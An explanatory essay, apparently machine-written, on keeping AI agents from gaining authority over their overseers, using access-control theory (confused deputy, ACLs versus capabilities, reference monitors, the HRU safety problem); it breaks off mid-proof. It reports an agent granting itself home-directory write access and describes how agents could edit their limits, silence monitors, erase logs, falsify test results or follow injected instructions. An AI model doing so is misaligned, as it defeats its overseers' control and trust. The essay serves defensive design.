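# Preventing AI agents from acquiring authority over their own overseers

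## Agents, overseers and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. Tools let the agent do almost anything ordinary software can do, such as search the web, edit a file, run a command or send an email. Because these actions affect real systems, the people who deploy an agent also set up overseers, which are whatever checks, limits or scores the agent. An overseer can be a person who approves risky actions, a second program that watches the agent, a settings file that marks what is off limits, or a scoring system that grades the result.

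The overseers are themselves software and files, often on the same computer as the agent and under the same user account. An agent with the right tools may therefore be able to change them, either directly or through another program. Whether it can is a question of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with which programs may do what to which resources. The field is more than fifty years old, and its standard account of how a program comes to misuse rights it legitimately holds, the confused deputy, applies closely to agents.

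### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text and cannot run anything itself. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle that follows. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software reads the request, performs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. The software that handles these requests is called the runtime, and it can carry out or refuse each one. It runs on the user's side for some tools and on the model company's servers for others, such as web search.

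Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a colleague's email. The model outputs a request to send a message, including the address and text. The runtime attaches an access token that the user supplied during set-up, and the mail server checks the token and sends the message. The token proves that the call comes from software the user once connected to the account, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted this message or where the address came from. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace the security problem to the fact that the actor that chooses an action, the person who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call can all be different parties.

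This arrangement helps defenders because the model has no rights of its own and can act only through software that could refuse its requests. Tools that run arbitrary commands weaken this protection. One approved call can start a program that opens hundreds of files, and the runtime does not check those later steps, so limiting them requires a separate control on the program. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an agent that can run commands can delete files, send data elsewhere, or change its own rules.

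### Four kinds of overseer

The most familiar overseer is a person. The runtime holds back the agent's proposed call, shows it on screen and waits for the person to approve or reject it. An agent has authority over this overseer if it can get a call approved without the person judging the actual action, for example by adding a standing rule that allows such calls without asking, or by describing the action misleadingly.

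Human approval can also fail, and often does, even when the agent has no control over it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers that replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in these numbers, which it published to justify making that check the default, but the gap is very large. The standing rules that users write for shell commands bear more directly on control of the overseer. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written such rules, many of them broad enough to let practically any command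 through. Each rule is an entry in a settings file, so anything that can write to the file can add one.

A monitor is an automated check, such as a simple filter or a second language model, on what the agent proposes or has already done. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate reviewer agent can assess requests that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI also runs a model over its own Codex logs when a security alert comes in, to help staff tell expected behaviour from trouble (OpenAI, 2026). To gain authority over a monitor, an agent would have to stop it, change its instructions or control what it reads. The Codex reviewer works from a written policy, which a user can customise in a local file. An agent that runs under the user's account can often edit the user's files, so it is important that an administrator's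 requirements take precedence over the user's policy. The reviewer also considers only actions that ask to cross the agent's existing boundary, so widening that boundary leaves it fewer actions to review, even if the reviewer itself is unchanged.

Boundaries of that kind are set in settings and policy files, which are overseers too. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes a runtime that blocks its agent from changing certain settings: the directories the agent may write to, the people who may send it messages, the address and token that guard its own interface, the commands it may not run, and a switch that governs writing after it has read untrusted material. The refusal for write directories cites as its reason an incident that, as described, involved no attacker: an agent asked to create a file gave itself write access to the whole home directory and then wrote there.

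Specialists distinguish deciding a single request under the rules from changing the rules, which they call policy administration. An agent often needs decisions on requests but seldom needs to change the rules. Other people's files can, however, change them on its behalf. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that when a runtime merges permission rules from every source, a code repository can grant itself rights. The safer design lets only the user's own files loosen the rules. The user then gets more approval requests, at least until they have written some rules.

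Scoring systems are the remaining kind of overseer. Automated tests decide whether a coding task is done, a second model grades an answer, and during training a reward system scores behaviour to determine how the model is changed. An agent that can edit the tests, the stored score or the text that the grader reads has authority over how it is scored. The damage extends further in training than in ordinary use, because a corrupted reward shapes later versions of the model.

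### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case of a program misusing its own rights, which involved no AI and possibly no malice. Hardy's "nearly true story" is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code. The compiler was stored in a system directory named SYSX. When starting it, a customer could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also made the compiler record statistics on which language features people used in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory, SYSX.

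The same directory held BILL, the billing records. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered SYSX, and allowed it, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse output names in other directories, but customers had good reason to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with a right to use SYSX might well want to send output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it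 and became wrong only when they granted the licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Changing the operating system's rules worked no better. Each clause that allowed a new class of accesses opened security holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

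Narrowing the compiler's licence would limit the damage but would not remove the confusion. If STAT were the only file in SYSX that the compiler could write to, BILL would be safe, but a customer could still name STAT as the output file and destroy the statistics. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a different solution that STAT needs protection too.

Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the customer's right to write the customer's files and its own right to write in SYSX, but when it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which right it was using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage rights from multiple sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using those rights inappropriately. In the paper's simplified version of the story, the compiler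 itself keeps the billing file, so its access to BILL is proper and only the purpose of the write is wrong.

The system's programmers added a patch, a call for "switching hats", that let the compiler ask to open a file under the customer's rights alone. A request to open BILL would then fail. The patch worked for two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more, and rights over things other than files had their own mechanisms.

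Hardy recommends using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the output. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to supply, and typing its name would not grant access. The usual alternative is an access-control list (ACL), which is kept with a resource and records which identities may do what to it. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that ACLs do not solve the problem.

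In writing about AI, a "capability" is usually something a model is able to do. In access control, it is a token that grants access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it in its glossary as an "unforgeable ticket". The word has only this access-control meaning below. The "POSIX capabilities" found in some operating systems are different from both, being a fixed set of flags for broad powers. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) advises readers to concentrate on the underlying ideas and not let the word mislead them.

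### The agent as deputy

An agent can be in the same position as the compiler. A user has connected it to an email account and a folder of documents, and asks it to summarize a web page. The runtime fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, next to the user's request. The page's author has included a sentence ordering that documents be sent to an outside address. If the model treats this sentence as an instruction, it proposes a call to send the documents, and the runtime carries it out with the user's credentials. Text like this, which the agent reads as part of its material and the model treats as an instruction, is called a prompt injection. The page's author could not have opened the documents, so the request succeeded only because of someone else's rights, as with BILL.

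Some writers use the term "confused deputy" more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack using a relation R, the set of permitted (actor, resource) pairs. The user who gave the command lacks access, (user, resource) ∉ R, but the agent has it, (agent, resource) ∈ R, and uses it to serve the user. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database. In the web-page case, the user is entitled to the documents but the stranger who wrote the page is not. Surapani and colleagues count that case as a variant of the same problem. Their usage seems better, since the structure is identical once the page's author takes the employee's place.

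An attacker can have more control over an agent than Tymshare's customer had over the compiler. The customer could choose only where a fixed kind of output went, whereas injected text can influence which tool the model calls and with what arguments. Prompt injection is also harder to fix. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating the command from the data, and the database engine enforces the separation. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. The article therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and tells developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with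 direct access to the agent's tools. It also passes on a rule of thumb that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with an automated check switched on. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its own automatic reviewer, the attacker's chosen action happened in 5.83% of attacked runs. The attackers had tuned their material against an older Claude model, and different attacks might succeed more or less often. Limiting an agent's permissions would be worthwhile even if the true success rate were very low, because the limits still hold when an injection succeeds.

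If an agent's tools can reach an overseer, injected text can reach the overseer through them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* gives the example of an agent that can add to the list of permitted senders, and might do so because of instructions in a message it is reading.

### Permission and authority

It can be hard to see which tools reach which overseers. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A permission is a right to act on something directly, while authority covers every effect a program can cause, either directly or through other programs that act on what it does. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, so Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

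A program can have considerable authority over a monitor that it has no permission to stop or edit. For example, an office backup program that takes servers offline at night can write to a maintenance list. The monitor raises an alarm when a server stops responding, unless that server is on the list. The backup program can therefore silence the monitor for any server at any hour by adding the server's name to the list.

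Someone who checked only the monitor's own permissions would not find the problem. The authority exists because the program can write the list, the monitor can read it, and the monitor's code skips whatever is on it. The office could fix this with any one of three changes: take away the program's write permission, stop the monitor from reading the list, or have the monitor raise the alarm anyway with a note about maintenance.

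Miller and Shapiro conclude that an analyst who knows only how permissions are arranged can reliably answer only "no" or "maybe" when asked whether a program might one day gain some right. Narrowing a "maybe" requires knowing how the programs in between behave. They also point out that the old principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. Assuming the backup program needs the list for its work, it satisfies least permission but not least authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms. The older literature uses them inconsistently. *Capability Myths Demolished*, for example, uses "authority" for the plain ability to access a resource, which is closer to permission.

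### Ambient authority and the reference monitor

Tymshare's operating system did not require the compiler to specify which right it was using. Miller and colleagues call rights of this sort ambient authority. A program exercises them by naming a resource, because of the identity it runs under. They compare this to a door that has no key and opens when the right person walks up. Opening a file on a Unix system works this way. If an agent's commands run under a user's account, and the user owns the settings file, then a command that names the file can rewrite it. The agent gets that right from the account, even if nobody decided to grant it.

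Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The monitor has to meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the check is no longer subject to it. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case. The operating system GCOS III met none of these requirements. The hardware kept a user's program inside its own memory but suspended that check during most of the operating system's work on the program's behalf. The operating system and its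 supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and attackers had repeatedly broken in.

A monitor that watches an agent is usually not a reference monitor, and a rule in the model's prompt certainly isn't one. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so that text can override the rule. A second model that reviews actions is separate from the first and works better, but it still reads text that the agent controls, and nobody can test a large language model completely. OpenAI acknowledges that its reviewer is not a deterministic guarantee and should complement good sandbox design. A sandbox, which is a technical boundary on where the agent's programs can write and what they can connect to, is a much better candidate for meeting Anderson's requirements.

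Even a check outside the model fails if the agent can bypass it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes a test for such bypasses. The developer tries to write to each protected location with every tool in every mode, and the runtime should refuse each time. The developer then calls the interfaces that change settings, once with the person's credential and once with the agent's, and only the person's call should succeed.

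### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether such designs work includes formal proofs, publicly reported cases, audits and controlled tests. A formal proof covers every possible run of a simplified mathematical system, and applies to a real product only as far as the product matches the mathematics. For example, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that access-control and capability systems are fundamentally different and formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks. A publicly reported case establishes that a fault existed, but gives little idea how common it is. Audits of deployed systems can measure how common faults are, but only for the systems the auditors chose and the faults they knew to look for. Controlled tests compare designs under the same attacks. Anderson wrote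 in 1972 that when a "tiger team", a group that tried to break into a system to test it, failed, the system's security was unknown, and the same is true of these tests.

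## Access-control lists and capabilities compared

Any system that controls access needs a record of who may do what to which resource. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes this record as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, a program or user with its own set of powers, and each column stands for an object, such as a file, a terminal or another program. The cell A[i,j] lists the actions that domain i may take on object j, such as "read" or "write".

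Most cells are empty, so designers don't store the table whole. They can store it by column, as an access-control list (ACL) for each object, or by row, as a list for each domain of the objects it may use and how. Lampson calls an entry in a row a capability. Many systems of the time used both methods. They checked the file's ACL when a program opened it, then gave the program a capability for its later reads and writes.

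ACLs and capabilities seem to record the same table of permissions, ACLs by resource and capabilities by the user or program that holds them. Many computer scientists concluded that the two are therefore equivalent. If they were right, choosing between them would not affect whether an agent can gain authority over its overseers.

### Why the two are not equivalent

Miller and colleagues call this conclusion the Equivalence Myth. They object that the matrix records only current permissions, such as who may write to a settings file, and not who may change those permissions later. ACL systems and capability systems have different rules for changing permissions. Lampson did propose such rules, but the matrix became well known without them.

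Under the rules in Lampson's paper, a domain that has "control" of another may remove rights from the other's row. A domain that holds a right marked with a "copy flag" may copy that right into another row. An object's owner may add any right to the object's column. Lampson left open whether an owner should also be able to remove rights, but suggested that, if so, a domain with "protected" access to the object should keep its rights. This exception was mainly for debuggers, programs that inspect and control another program while someone looks for its faults. Without it, a faulty program that owned itself could remove the debugger's access, just as an AI agent might remove its monitor's access.

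If two systems started with identical matrices and differed only in this exception, a program could shut out its debugger in one but not in the other. Lampson also found that the rules for copying and owning did not let a domain stop a subordinate program from cooperating with an outside one, "for example, from cheating on a test". The suggested remedy was to require a separate right, "augment", for adding to the subordinate's row.

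### Seven properties

Miller and colleagues compare the models on seven properties. They use "capabilities" to mean object capabilities, which are references from one program object to another. They distinguish these from the popular picture of capabilities as keys that a holder can copy and give to anyone, because some common criticisms are true only of such keys. In the table below, a "subject" is anything to which the system gives its own set of rights, such as a user account or a running program.

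| Property | ACLs | Copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring to a resource always conveys the right to it | no | no | yes |
| Subjects can create new subjects | not in practice | yes | yes |
| Each subject manages its own rights | not in practice | yes | yes |
| A subject must select the right it uses | no | yes | yes |
| Resources can be subjects too | unspecified | no | yes |
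| Passing on a right requires access to the recipient | unspecified | no | yes |
| Subjects can create new resources | yes | yes | yes |

The most important difference is in how a program refers to a resource. Under an ACL it uses a name, such as a file path, and anyone can write down any name. The right to the file is in a separate list, and the system matches the two only when a request arrives. One party can therefore supply the name while another supplies the right, as happened with Hardy's compiler. An object capability both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it, so a program cannot refer to a resource that it has no right to use. Miller and colleagues call this "no designation without authority" and argue that no ACL system can have this property.

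Miller and Shapiro illustrate the point with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The first, cp, receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must run with the right to open any file its user might name. The second, cat, can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened and passed to it, so it needs no other rights. On a real Unix system, cat still runs with all the user's rights, but it would work even if a designer removed the rights it doesn't need.

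Ordinary users could grant capabilities without noticing. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) describes a hypothetical word processor that starts with no access to any file. When the user picks a document in the "open" window, the operating system opens that document and passes it to the program. The user opens the file as usual, but the program can damage only that file. An agent's runtime could treat attachments the same way, so that attaching a file to a request both identifies it and grants access to it. This would also remove an approval prompt, which is useful because people approve such prompts so readily.

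Joining name and right also rules out ambient authority, because a program chooses which right to use when it chooses a reference. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it acts like someone with a ring of keys who takes the name of a door from a stranger and tries every key until one fits. A runtime that holds several tokens for an agent and attaches whichever one suits the server's address does nearly the same thing, since the address may come from a prompt injection.

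ACL systems and capability systems also differ in who may edit rights. All the ACL systems that Miller and colleagues knew of had an owner or an edit permission for each resource, and whoever has either can generally change the resource's whole list. A program running under the owner's account can therefore use the resource and decide who else may use it. In a capability system, a program manages only the references it holds. It can drop one or pass one on, but it can't add a right that nobody gave it. This makes it harder for an agent to widen its own permissions, but also harder for a security team to narrow them later, because the team can't directly remove references the agent already holds.

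The rules for passing on a right matter just as much. In an object-capability system, a program can pass on a reference only by sending a message to a recipient it already has a reference to. If capabilities were copyable keys, a holder could give a copy to anyone. An agent with a reference to a customer database and none to the outside world cannot hand the database to an outsider. The standard Unix and Windows NT file systems have no such control over delegation, and Miller and colleagues find that they also lack five of the other properties.

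Least privilege requires a system to divide both programs and resources finely. An ACL has to name its subjects, so administrators want a fairly stable set of names and in practice use accounts. Capability systems treat each running copy of a program as a separate subject, so a user can start a program with only some of the user's rights. Nearly all systems let programs create new resources with their own access rights. The exception is the fixed set of POSIX flags, where a single flag covers changing the owner of any file on the machine.

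Composability, the remaining property, means that a resource can itself hold and use references. For example, a programmer can put a small program in front of a file and hand out a reference to the program instead of the file. The recipient uses the program as if it were the file, and the program can filter requests or stop forwarding them.

### Obtaining, confining and withdrawing references

An object-capability system allows only four ways to get a reference:

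- Initial conditions: whoever set up the system gave the program the reference before anything ran.
- Parenthood: a program that creates an object receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator gives the new object some of the references that the creator holds.
- Introduction: a program that holds references to both B and C sends B a message containing the reference to C.

Miller and Shapiro summarize these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The rules hold only if programs cannot forge a reference, read another object's private state or communicate through shared global variables. C++ does not meet these conditions because a program can turn any number into a reference to memory, and Java does not meet them because it has global variables.

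Confinement follows from these rules. The system forms a graph in which each object is a dot and each reference is an arrow. If no path connects the agent's part of the graph to the settings file, no series of permitted messages can create one, because no object holds references to both parts. In a real agent, though, the runtime usually holds references to both the agent and the settings file, so a path exists. Confinement then depends on the runtime never passing the agent its reference to the settings file, and someone has to check the runtime's code.

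Confining a stranger's program takes the further step of obtaining only its code, wrapped in a way that both sides trust to contain no references, and starting it with references the user chooses. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer one doesn't trust. The buyer can enter private figures safely because no wires come out of the box. If the manufacturer instead offers a service that is already running, the user can't tell what it is connected to. Many of the tools that agents use are services running on other companies' machines, so this technique can't confine them. It also covers only communication by permitted messages, not signals hidden in, for example, the timing of a program's work.

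A program can withdraw a capability it has granted, though critics have often claimed otherwise. Nobody can remove a reference from the program that holds it, but Redell described a way around this in 1974. Suppose a program called Alice needs to give another, Bob, temporary access to a third, Carol. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch, then gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. The forwarder passes Bob's messages to Carol until Alice uses the switch, which makes the pair drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has the forwarder, but it can no longer reach Carol. If Bob passed the forwarder on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

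Alice must set up the forwarder in advance, because she can't revoke a direct reference to Carol once Bob has it. An AI agent's runtime should therefore hand out forwarders by default and leave control of revocation with the user or an administrator. As Miller and colleagues explain, neither confinement nor revocation works with copyable keys, which probably accounts for the belief that capabilities can't provide them. Confinement fails because a key can be passed to anyone, and revocation fails because nobody can put a forwarder in front of a door.

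### A coding agent under both designs

Suppose that a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Five resources matter: the source files, the stored test results, the agent's settings file, the log in which a monitor records the agent's actions, and a key for deploying the program to customers. The agent and the monitor both run on the developer's laptop. A build server runs the official tests and deploys releases, while the security team reads the settings and the log. The access matrix might look like this:

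| | Source files | Test results | Settings file | Monitor's log | Deployment key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's account | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |
| Build server | read | read, write | none | none | read |
| Security team | none | none | read | read | none |

If the agent runs under the developer's account, as coding agents often do, it has no row of its own in the table and gets the developer's nine rights on five resources. It needs three of them to fix the bug: reading and writing the source files and reading the test results. With the other six, the agent could change its own limits, erase the record of its actions, mark a failed test as passed and read the deployment key. If the account also owns the files, the agent can edit their ACLs and let other accounts in. The same account can also open everything else on the laptop, such as email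 and other projects, which the table leaves out.

Under the other design, the runtime starts the agent with no rights and gives it references for the task. One lets it read and write the source files, another lets it read the test results, and a third lets it call a test runner to run the tests. The agent has three rights on two of the five resources. It can still name the settings file in a request, but the runtime refuses the request because the name carries no right. The runtime records each call in the log through a reference that it does not give to the agent.

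The test runner executes code that the agent has just written, and this code acts with the runner's rights, which a count of the agent's own permissions would not include. If the runner works under the developer's account, the agent regains all nine rights. The runner should have only a copy of the source files and a place to write its output, and the code under test should not be able to write the final result. The agent's reference to the source files should also exclude the tests.

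The comparison is arguably unfair to ACLs. An administrator can create a separate account for the agent and add it to the source files' list with read and write permission, and to the test results' list with read permission. The matrix then has a fourth row with exactly the three rights that the task needs. Anyone who runs agents under ACLs should do at least this.

References still have an advantage when the task changes. The next bug may need different files, so the administrator must edit the lists again. The administrator may add new entries without removing the old ones, and the account then gradually collects every right that any task has needed. Two agents working at once under the account share all these rights. If an agent starts a helper to read some documentation, the helper also gets write access to the source files, unless someone creates another account for it. With references,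 the agent can give the helper access to only the documentation.

ACLs can also be much more precise than accounts. *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (Abadi, Birrell and Wobber, 2005) proposed an operating system in which the name on a request includes the program that logged the user in, the user, and every program started since. Each ACL is a pattern that the whole name must match. The ACL for the settings file could then admit the developer working in a settings editor, but only if no agent appears in the name. An agent can't get around this by starting another program, because the new program's name includes the agent's.

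This would protect the settings file well, but Abadi and colleagues let administrators mark some programs as services, which run under their own names regardless of who started them. A service that edits settings for any caller would have to check its callers itself. The names also identify programs rather than tasks, so the lists can't distinguish two runs of the same agent unless each run adopts a separate role and someone writes lists that use those roles.

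### What access-control lists do better

An investigator can find out who has access to the deployment key by reading the key's access-control list (ACL). In a capability system, the investigator would have to search every capability that every program holds, and everything reachable through those capabilities. Withdrawing access is also simple with an ACL. An administrator deletes one entry, without anyone having set up a forwarder in advance, and all later attempts to open the file fail, although a program that already has it open may keep using it.

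ACLs also make it easier to ask who may change the rules. In the simplest arrangement, the list itself records who may edit it, starting with the resource's creator. A company may prefer a hierarchy, in which a department's administrator can change the lists of everyone in the department. This helps when an employee is ill and a colleague needs a file, but it gives administrators a lot of unchecked power. Designers in the 1970s therefore suggested that the system could delay such a change for a day, or hold it until a second person requested the same change. These would be good safeguards for an agent's settings, which seldom need to change quickly.

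Two established forms of access control separate the power to use a right from the power to assign it. Role-based access control gives rights to roles, such as developer or auditor, and then gives roles to people or programs. Its administrative version adds roles for those who may change these assignments. An agent can use every right of the developer role without being able to add rights to that role or give itself another role.

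Mandatory access control overrides the permissions that resource owners set. An administrator labels programs and resources, and the system compares the labels at every access, whatever the ACLs allow. The military version protects secrets by letting a program read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so information can't flow to a lower level. Protecting an overseer from tampering requires a different rule: a program labelled untrusted may not write to anything labelled trusted. In the example, if the administrator labels the agent untrusted and the test results, settings file and log trusted, the agent can no longer write to those three resources, even though it still runs under the developer's account. It keeps its other six rights, including permission to read the deployment key, so the administrator would need a secrecy label to block that.

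Capability systems can enforce such rules too. Miller and Shapiro build the military version from a one-way channel, which consists of one object that accepts a number and another that returns it. The less trusted program gets only the first object and the more trusted program gets only the second, so numbers can pass only from the less trusted program to the more trusted one, and references can't pass at all. This depends on how the two objects behave, so an auditor has to read their code, whereas an auditor of mandatory access control can check labels. For a company with hundreds of agents, the labels seem much easier to manage.

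Administrators can use access-control lists and capabilities together. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that gives an agent capabilities and also sets a ceiling on its rights at launch. The agent has a right only if it holds a capability for it and the ceiling allows it. A person's approval is an additional condition and does not create rights by itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, which takes the ceiling for the whole task from trusted input and gives each agent working on the task its own capabilities within that ceiling. It seems right to use central rules to limit what an agent may ever receive and capabilities to grant what it gets at a given time.

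### Objections to capabilities

It is hard to know who has access in a capability system, and careful programming can make it harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of every program with permission to use a compromised object. If Alice has followed good practice and given Bob a forwarder, the list omits Bob even though he can use the object.

Habitat Chronicles replies that ACLs don't reveal who has access either, because people who can't delegate a right share their passwords, and many assistants know their boss's. An ACL therefore shows whom to hold responsible, not necessarily who can get in. In the coding agent example, the ACL for the settings file lists the developer but doesn't show that an agent is using the developer's account. The investigator still has no list of who has access. The essay's solution is a forwarder that records who received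 it and why, so that later use can be traced. This helps, but if the recipient quietly passes the forwarder to someone else, the record still has the first recipient's name.

Others worry that rights will spread as agents hand tasks to one another. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the rights which that part needs. *AgentCap* (2026) turns a version of this into a rule for signed tokens. A token authorizes an action a on a resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and a number d of further delegations. An agent may derive a new token from it only if

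a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The new token can't permit more calls or last longer than the old one, and because d falls at every step, the delegation chain must end. But the action and the resource stay the same, so a token for a whole folder still covers the whole folder, however many agents pass it on. This rule alone therefore does not achieve what *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends.

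A capability can also be too broad to begin with. A reference to the developer's entire home directory is a valid capability, and an agent that holds it can do most of what it could under the developer's account. Habitat Chronicles describes small programs that narrow capabilities, which is called attenuation. For example, a program can turn access to a whole file system into permission to read a single file. Writing these programs is ordinary programming, but someone has to decide what each task needs, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to grant access to everything.

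Existing software is a bigger obstacle to using capabilities. A coding agent relies on compilers and other development tools that open files by name under the user's account, and rewriting them all is unrealistic. A sandbox that contains only the files for the task is a decent substitute. The tools can still open files by name, but they can't open the settings file or the deployment key because neither is in the sandbox.

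### Tokens in a model's text

Another objection applies especially to language models and has a precedent in Boebert's 1984 argument that capability systems could not enforce military secrecy rules. A program with low clearance could store its capability for writing to a low-level file inside that file. A program with high clearance could then read the capability and use it to write secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can store and send capabilities as ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, with different operations for each.

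If an access token is in a language model's input, the model can copy it anywhere it writes, because the token is just a string of characters. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list places where copies end up, including the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. An attacker can also use prompt injection to ask the model for the token directly. If the token works for whoever presents it, anyone with a copy has the same access as the original holder.

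The runtime should hold the token and give the model only a label for it. Capability systems have long worked this way. As Miller and Shapiro explain, a program typically refers to a capability by its position in the program's own list. The number 3 may mean a source file in one program's list and nothing in another's, so copying the number does not give access. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model only proposes actions and never receives credentials, and the software that executes the actions accepts only tokens that the control system has issued. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping the private keys in a secure module that returns only signed or encrypted results.

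Kenney and colleagues tested a product of their own company that works on this principle. Code run by the agent could use a GitHub account, but they did not find its credential in any of the places they checked, and it did not reach any of the other servers they contacted. They made only 16 checks, so the test demonstrates that the arrangement works but provides little evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

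*AgentCap* adds protection in case a token leaks. Its gateway checks which agent is presenting the token, so a different agent can't use a copy. This brings identity back into a capability system, which purists may dislike, but it seems a sensible precaution when tokens are only strings of characters.

None of these measures narrows the agent's existing rights. Kenney and colleagues rate the danger from an over-privileged connection at 20 out of 25 without their product and still at 15 with it, because a token that permits writing does so wherever it is stored. An injected instruction doesn't need to contain the token either, because if it gets the model to use label 3, the runtime will find the right token.

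## Can it be proved that an agent will never gain a given right?

The designs above limit the rights an agent has when it starts. An administrator also needs to know which rights the agent could gain later, as programs create files, start other programs and pass rights to one another. Computer scientists call this the safety problem: from a given starting state, can subject s ever obtain right r over object o? For example, s might be an agent and o its settings file.

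The answer depends on the rules for changing rights. If designers can write any rules, no algorithm can answer the question for every system. With some fixed sets of rules, a computer can answer it quickly. For one operating system kernel, seL4, researchers have proved that the actual code enforces limits on the rights programs can gain.

### The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave the problem its standard form. In its model, a configuration is a triple (S, O, P) of the current subjects S, the current objects O, and an access matrix P of the kind Lampson described. Every subject also counts as an object, because one program can have rights over another.

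Only six primitive operations can change a configuration:

- enter a right into a cell
- delete a right from a cell
- create a subject
- create an object
- destroy a subject
- destroy an object

The designer of a system combines these operations into a finite list of commands. A command may first check that certain rights are present, and then performs a fixed sequence of operations. This one lets a file's owner give someone else permission to write to it:

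```
command CONFER_write(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter write into (friend, file)
end
```

A command can't check that a right is absent, and it has no loops or branches. The model leaves out everything else that programs do.

A command "leaks" a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not already contain r. A starting configuration Q₀ is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands leads from Q₀ to a configuration Q (written Q₀ ⊢* Q) in which some command leaks r. Otherwise, Q₀ is safe for r.

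Leaks are often harmless, since an owner causes one by sharing a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing. For example, an administrator would remove the developer to test whether an agent could gain write permission on its settings file without the developer's help. But if the agent runs under the developer's account, the two are a single subject in the matrix, so the administrator can't remove the developer without also removing the agent.

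### Why no algorithm answers the general question

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. Its rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether the machine will ever reach its final state.

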